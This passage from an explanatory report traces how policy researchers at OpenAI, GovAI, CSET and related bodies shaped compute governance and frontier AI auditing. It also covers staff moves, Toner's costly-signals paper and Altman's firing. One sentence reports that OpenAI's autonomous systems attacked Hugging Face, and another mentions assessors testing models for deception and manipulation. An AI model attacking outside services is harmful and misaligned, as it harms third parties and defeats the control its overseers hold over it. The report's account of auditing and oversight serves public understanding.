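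A regulator also needs to know who is building what. Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of GovAI and Belfield of CSER led *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Brundage and O'Keefe also co-wrote. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and two people cannot both have the same chip. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

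Sastry and colleagues described three ways governments could use computing power to govern AI. They could see who is able to train large models, for example through a register of advanced chips. They could steer computing power towards useful research. They could also enforce rules, for instance with chips that refuse to join very large clusters. The 2020 paper had recommended that laboratories measure their computing power voluntarily, but four years later Sastry and colleagues were discussing how governments could require laboratories to report it.

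They did not recommend all of these tools, warning that some could invade privacy, expose trade secrets or concentrate power, and they suggested leaving small-scale computing alone. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Sara Hooker, who had co-written both the 2020 report and *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued later in 2024 that the link between computing power and risk was too uncertain for fixed thresholds to work well.

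### The auditors arrive

Auditing, the least developed of the 2020 proposals, became much more concrete after Brundage left OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defined an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's claims and practices by outsiders with secure access to private information. Many of its authors came from AVERI and GovAI, and seven had also worked on the 2020 report.

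They wanted auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can cause harm inside a company before its release, and good test results say little about who can steal it. They also proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can trust an audit:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and the authors recommended it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more private information, less reliance on what the company says and a broader look at its risks. They wanted the leading companies to reach it soon.
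- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

The hardest problem is keeping auditors independent when the company they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. They also proposed a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

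In 2025, GovAI advised companies on their safety frameworks, which state what dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Auditors can check whether the company keeps these specific promises. But GovAI staff were helping companies write the promises and also helping to design the audits, so GovAI would be a poor choice to judge whether a framework it had advised on was good enough.

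OpenAI already used outside testers, and said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that their work helped to "validate safety claims", which is close to the language of the 2020 report. The larger step came in 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Altman promised the same day that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

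Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, noted that the principles included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff would spend six weeks at the company examining its internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. That is much narrower than the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues had in mind.

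Critics thought it was also narrower than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that such work had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

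Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at CSER who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all. But he worried that auditors with a desk and a badge would make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. He was discussing Amodei's plan for Anthropic, but the same problem applies to OpenAI.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI. On 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

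The immediate causes of this deadline were more recent than the 2020 report. Altman's promise followed the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observed that OpenAI presented its pilot as a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Competition also worked differently than in FHI's model, because one company's offer of more scrutiny led a rival to match it, at least in public.

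The network's role is easier to see in the design of the audits. Staff from Apollo, METR and Transluce had co-written *Frontier AI Auditing* ten months before their organisations became OpenAI's assessors. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and the paper had recommended rules on both. OpenAI may not have taken them from the paper, since such rules are common in financial auditing. But it agreed its terms with organisations whose staff had already worked out what an audit should include.

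The December commitment leaves most of those terms open. It is voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

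## Who moved between the organisations, and what happened when their roles overlapped?

Several people who wrote about audits and licences changed employers, and the title pages of two reports by Brundage and colleagues make them easy to trace. The 2018 report on misuse lists 26 authors, and the 2020 report on checking developers' claims lists 59. Ten people wrote for both.

| Affiliation | Authors in 2018 | Authors in 2020 |
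|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 10 |
| FHI, which then included GovAI | 7 | 5 |
| CSER | 4 | 3 |
| CSET | Not yet founded | 4 |
| PAI | 0 | 3 |
| Elsewhere | 12 | 34 |

Brian Tse gave both FHI and PAI as his affiliations in 2020, and the table counts him under FHI.

OpenAI and these outside bodies supplied 14 of the 2018 report's 26 authors and 25 of the 2020 report's 59. Their combined share fell from 54% to 42% because the second report also included authors from Google, Intel and many more universities. OpenAI's own share rose from 12% to 17%.

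Six of the ten repeat authors had not moved. Jack Clark was still at OpenAI, Allan Dafoe at FHI, and Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. Paul Scharre was still at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The other four had changed employers. Miles Brundage had moved from FHI to OpenAI, and Carrick Flynn from FHI to CSET. Helen Toner had left Open Philanthropy for CSET, and Peter Eckersley had left the Electronic Frontier Foundation for PAI.

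Being listed as an author on the 2020 report is weak evidence that someone agreed with it. Some authors had only reviewed a section or contributed ideas at the workshop, and according to a note on the title page, authors other than the five leads did not necessarily endorse all of it.

### The documented moves

According to his website, Brundage was a research fellow at FHI from 2016 to 2018 and worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024. Toner has been at CSET since its founding, according to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*.

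GovAI's *Team* page lists Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe as affiliates. Leung helped found and lead GovAI before she worked for OpenAI. She is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and advises the prime minister on AI. O'Keefe wrote GovAI's proposal for a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. He was at OpenAI by April 2020 and is now director of research at the Institute for Law & AI.

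| Person | Move | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | FHI to OpenAI | 2018 | Brundage |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy to CSET | 2019 | ChinaTalk |
| Carrick Flynn | FHI to CSET | Between 2018 and 2020 | Title pages of the two reports |
| Peter Eckersley | Electronic Frontier Foundation to PAI | Between 2018 and 2020 | Title pages of the two reports |
| Jade Leung | FHI to OpenAI | Between 2020 and 2023 | Title pages of the 2020 report and *Frontier AI Regulation* |
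| Jade Leung | OpenAI to the UK's AI Security Institute | By 2026 | GovAI |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI to the Institute for Law & AI | By 2026 | GovAI |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI to a new non-profit | 2024 | Brundage |

OpenAI hired policy researchers from Oxford, and some of them later left for non-profits or government. GovAI's current industry ties are mostly with Google. Four of GovAI's listed affiliates, including its founder, Dafoe, work at Google DeepMind, and none is listed as working at OpenAI.

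### Why Brundage left

By 2024 Brundage was leading OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and advising its executives and board. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave three reasons for leaving that October and said he could not easily rank them.

He could no longer publish on every subject that mattered to him, because OpenAI had become so prominent that it reviewed its staff's work from many angles. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but they had become too restrictive for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and felt he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

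His remarks on bias also apply to the papers he wrote with outsiders while at OpenAI. He had tried to be impartial but was sure some bias remained, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry, given the money at stake. His complaint about publishing was that OpenAI limited the subjects he could cover, not that it altered his findings.

When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree, and he still encouraged most people who had the chance to work there to do so.

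Rosie Campbell, who worked on his team, was more critical. In May 2026 she testified at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its charitable mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. When OpenAI broke up the team, its members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She said it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without that work.

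Brundage had described the same change more mildly. He wrote that the team's economists were joining OpenAI's chief economist, its other members were going to various teams, and some projects were passing to a new group called Mission Alignment. Campbell was testifying for Musk's side, but she also had 18 months more hindsight than Brundage.

### Toner's paper on costly signals

Brundage left one organisation before he joined the next, but Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 while working at CSET, where she became director of strategy. The board governed the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and it could fire the chief executive.

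In October 2023, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner co-wrote. It asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. A company that promises to be careful tells outsiders very little, because a careless company can make the same promise. The paper recommended "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will cost the sender money, reputation or political support if it goes back on them. It described four kinds:

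- Tying hands means making a commitment in public, for example to test a model, so that breaking it is embarrassing.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building facilities for testing AI.
- Installment costs fall in the future, as when a developer agrees to continuing checks on its systems.
- Reducible costs are also paid at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

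Two of the paper's three case studies were about governments. One covered military AI, and the other covered democratic states' promises to respect rights and privacy when they use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic came up in the third, which was about how companies release language models.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Toner and her co-authors thought that researchers had received the card well but that it had done less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They acknowledged that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a quiet research preview, and that it ran on a model customers were already using. But they wrote that its success had apparently pushed other companies into "frantic corner-cutting".

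Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. The paper classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic could not recover what it lost by waiting. It therefore treated the delay as a sign that the company did not want to speed up the race. That evidence is ambiguous, though, because a company may also wait when its product is not ready.

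### Altman's objection

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper a few weeks before the board fired him. He complained in an email to colleagues that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's, according to a New York Times report copied on Readwise. He also tried to remove her from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which cited the Times.

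Toner's main complaint was about how Altman tried to remove her. In an interview quoted by Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, she said he "started lying to other board members" to push her out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports a similar account from a source for The New Yorker, who said Altman had set directors against each other.

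Altman's irritation is understandable, since directors do not usually compare their company unfavourably with its main rival in print. But OpenAI's directors were responsible for a non-profit's mission, not its sales. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the Musk trial that a non-profit's directors owe loyalty to its mission and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it. Musk's lawyers had hired him, but this part of his evidence described ordinary non-profit practice.

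Toner could have avoided the conflict by leaving OpenAI out of the paper, but then CSET's study of how AI companies signal their intentions would have omitted the best-known AI company.

### Did the paper lead to Altman's removal?

The board fired Altman in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had fired him left the board, including Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

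In the days between, an OpenAI lawyer put pressure on Toner too. She said the lawyer told her that the firing might destroy the company, and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. She replied that even OpenAI's destruction might be consistent with its mission. Robison (2023) reported the exchange in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, drawing on Toner's interview with the Wall Street Journal.

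Toner told the Journal that the board fired Altman because it did not trust him, not because of a dispute over AI safety. She later said that the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him when he tried to push her out. In her account, the quarrel over the paper added to their existing distrust of him.

Evidence from the 2026 trial mostly supports Toner. McCauley, who had been a director since 2018, said the board's concerns included Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior staff. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Toner and McCauley had reason to play down a personal quarrel, but Murati had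 not been on the board and her example did not concern the paper.

Asked about witnesses who said he had lied to or misled them, Altman said he did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" in testimony quoted in the Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). The jury sided with him and OpenAI on Musk's claims against them, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was not deciding whether the board had been right to fire him.

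The paper probably affected the timing of Altman's removal more than the decision to remove him. Directors were already considering it when the paper led to a confrontation that damaged what trust remained.

### How CSET responded

CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, defended the centre in an interview with Axios (2023). He called its work unbiased and nonpartisan, and said its researchers did not start with an ideology. He said the paper was mainly about governments, and that it was too early to tell how well the companies' signals were working. He also said he knew nothing about what had happened inside OpenAI.

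Murdick also described the board's power to dismiss Altman, which Altman had often cited to reassure governments, as a costly signal. He said people would now find out whether it mattered. By the paper's own standard, Altman's quick return made the signal much weaker, because three of the four directors who dismissed him had lost their seats. Murdick thought that people who wanted to release profitable products quickly now had an advantage, and found this concerning.

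The interview did not cover whether a CSET employee should sit on the board of a company that CSET studies. Toner left the board when Altman returned. This ended CSET's link to the board and settled the question in practice.

The first directors after Sam Altman's return were the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, who stayed on from the old board. Campbell testified that the newcomers lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. When Brundage left a year later, he was more hopeful, calling recent additions to the board steps in the right direction.

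Toner and McCauley, who helped to fire OpenAI's chief executive, now make up half of GovAI's board. The other two directors are Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Toner and McCauley's role in the firing is awkward for a body that advises AI companies, but it gives readers more reason to look for hostility towards OpenAI than for favouritism.

### Did shared funders and staff weaken independence?

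The most detailed complaint about these ties concerns CSET and Anthropic rather than OpenAI. It appears in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which used records obtained under freedom of information law. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He hired Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policy.

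Buchanan worked for the government under a law that lets it borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. At the time, almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021.

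Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic urged the next administration to keep those controls. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that AI specialists on loan from outside organisations might be shaping federal policy to suit those organisations' funders.

Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

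These people had close ties, but the records contain no evidence that a donor told anyone what to do. Because of the reimbursements, the government, not Moskovitz, bore the cost of Buchanan's work at the White House. CSET opened two years before Anthropic first raised money, so the investment in Anthropic cannot explain why Open Philanthropy decided to fund CSET. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, though this can still make a wealthy donor's views more prominent in government.

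Open Philanthropy had more direct ties to OpenAI, as it had given OpenAI a grant and its director had sat on OpenAI's board. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET. She co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with a rival, and then voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, though a critic could have expected her previous job to make her lenient towards the company.

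Toner went further in her criticism after leaving the board. In May 2024 she and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. They wrote that if any company could have done so, it would have been OpenAI, but that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". An interviewer from 80,000 Hours asked Toner, by then CSET's interim director, whether OpenAI was being cynical in presenting its part in a deal for a data centre in the United Arab Emirates as a win for democracy. She said it certainly looked that way to her.

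These examples are good evidence that the network did not keep Toner silent, but they come mostly from one unusually outspoken person. Her case also shows that overlapping roles can put pressure on outside research. Altman could not remove her from CSET, but he could try to remove her from OpenAI's board after she published a paper he disliked. A researcher who valued a board seat more than Toner did might have written a less critical paper.

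Criticism of OpenAI is also limited evidence of independence. Toner, McCauley and Brundage faulted the company, or the industry, for falling short on risks that OpenAI's founders had said they took seriously. People who share a funder and have worked together can disagree sharply about whether a company is keeping its promises, yet seldom ask whether they are worrying about the right risks.
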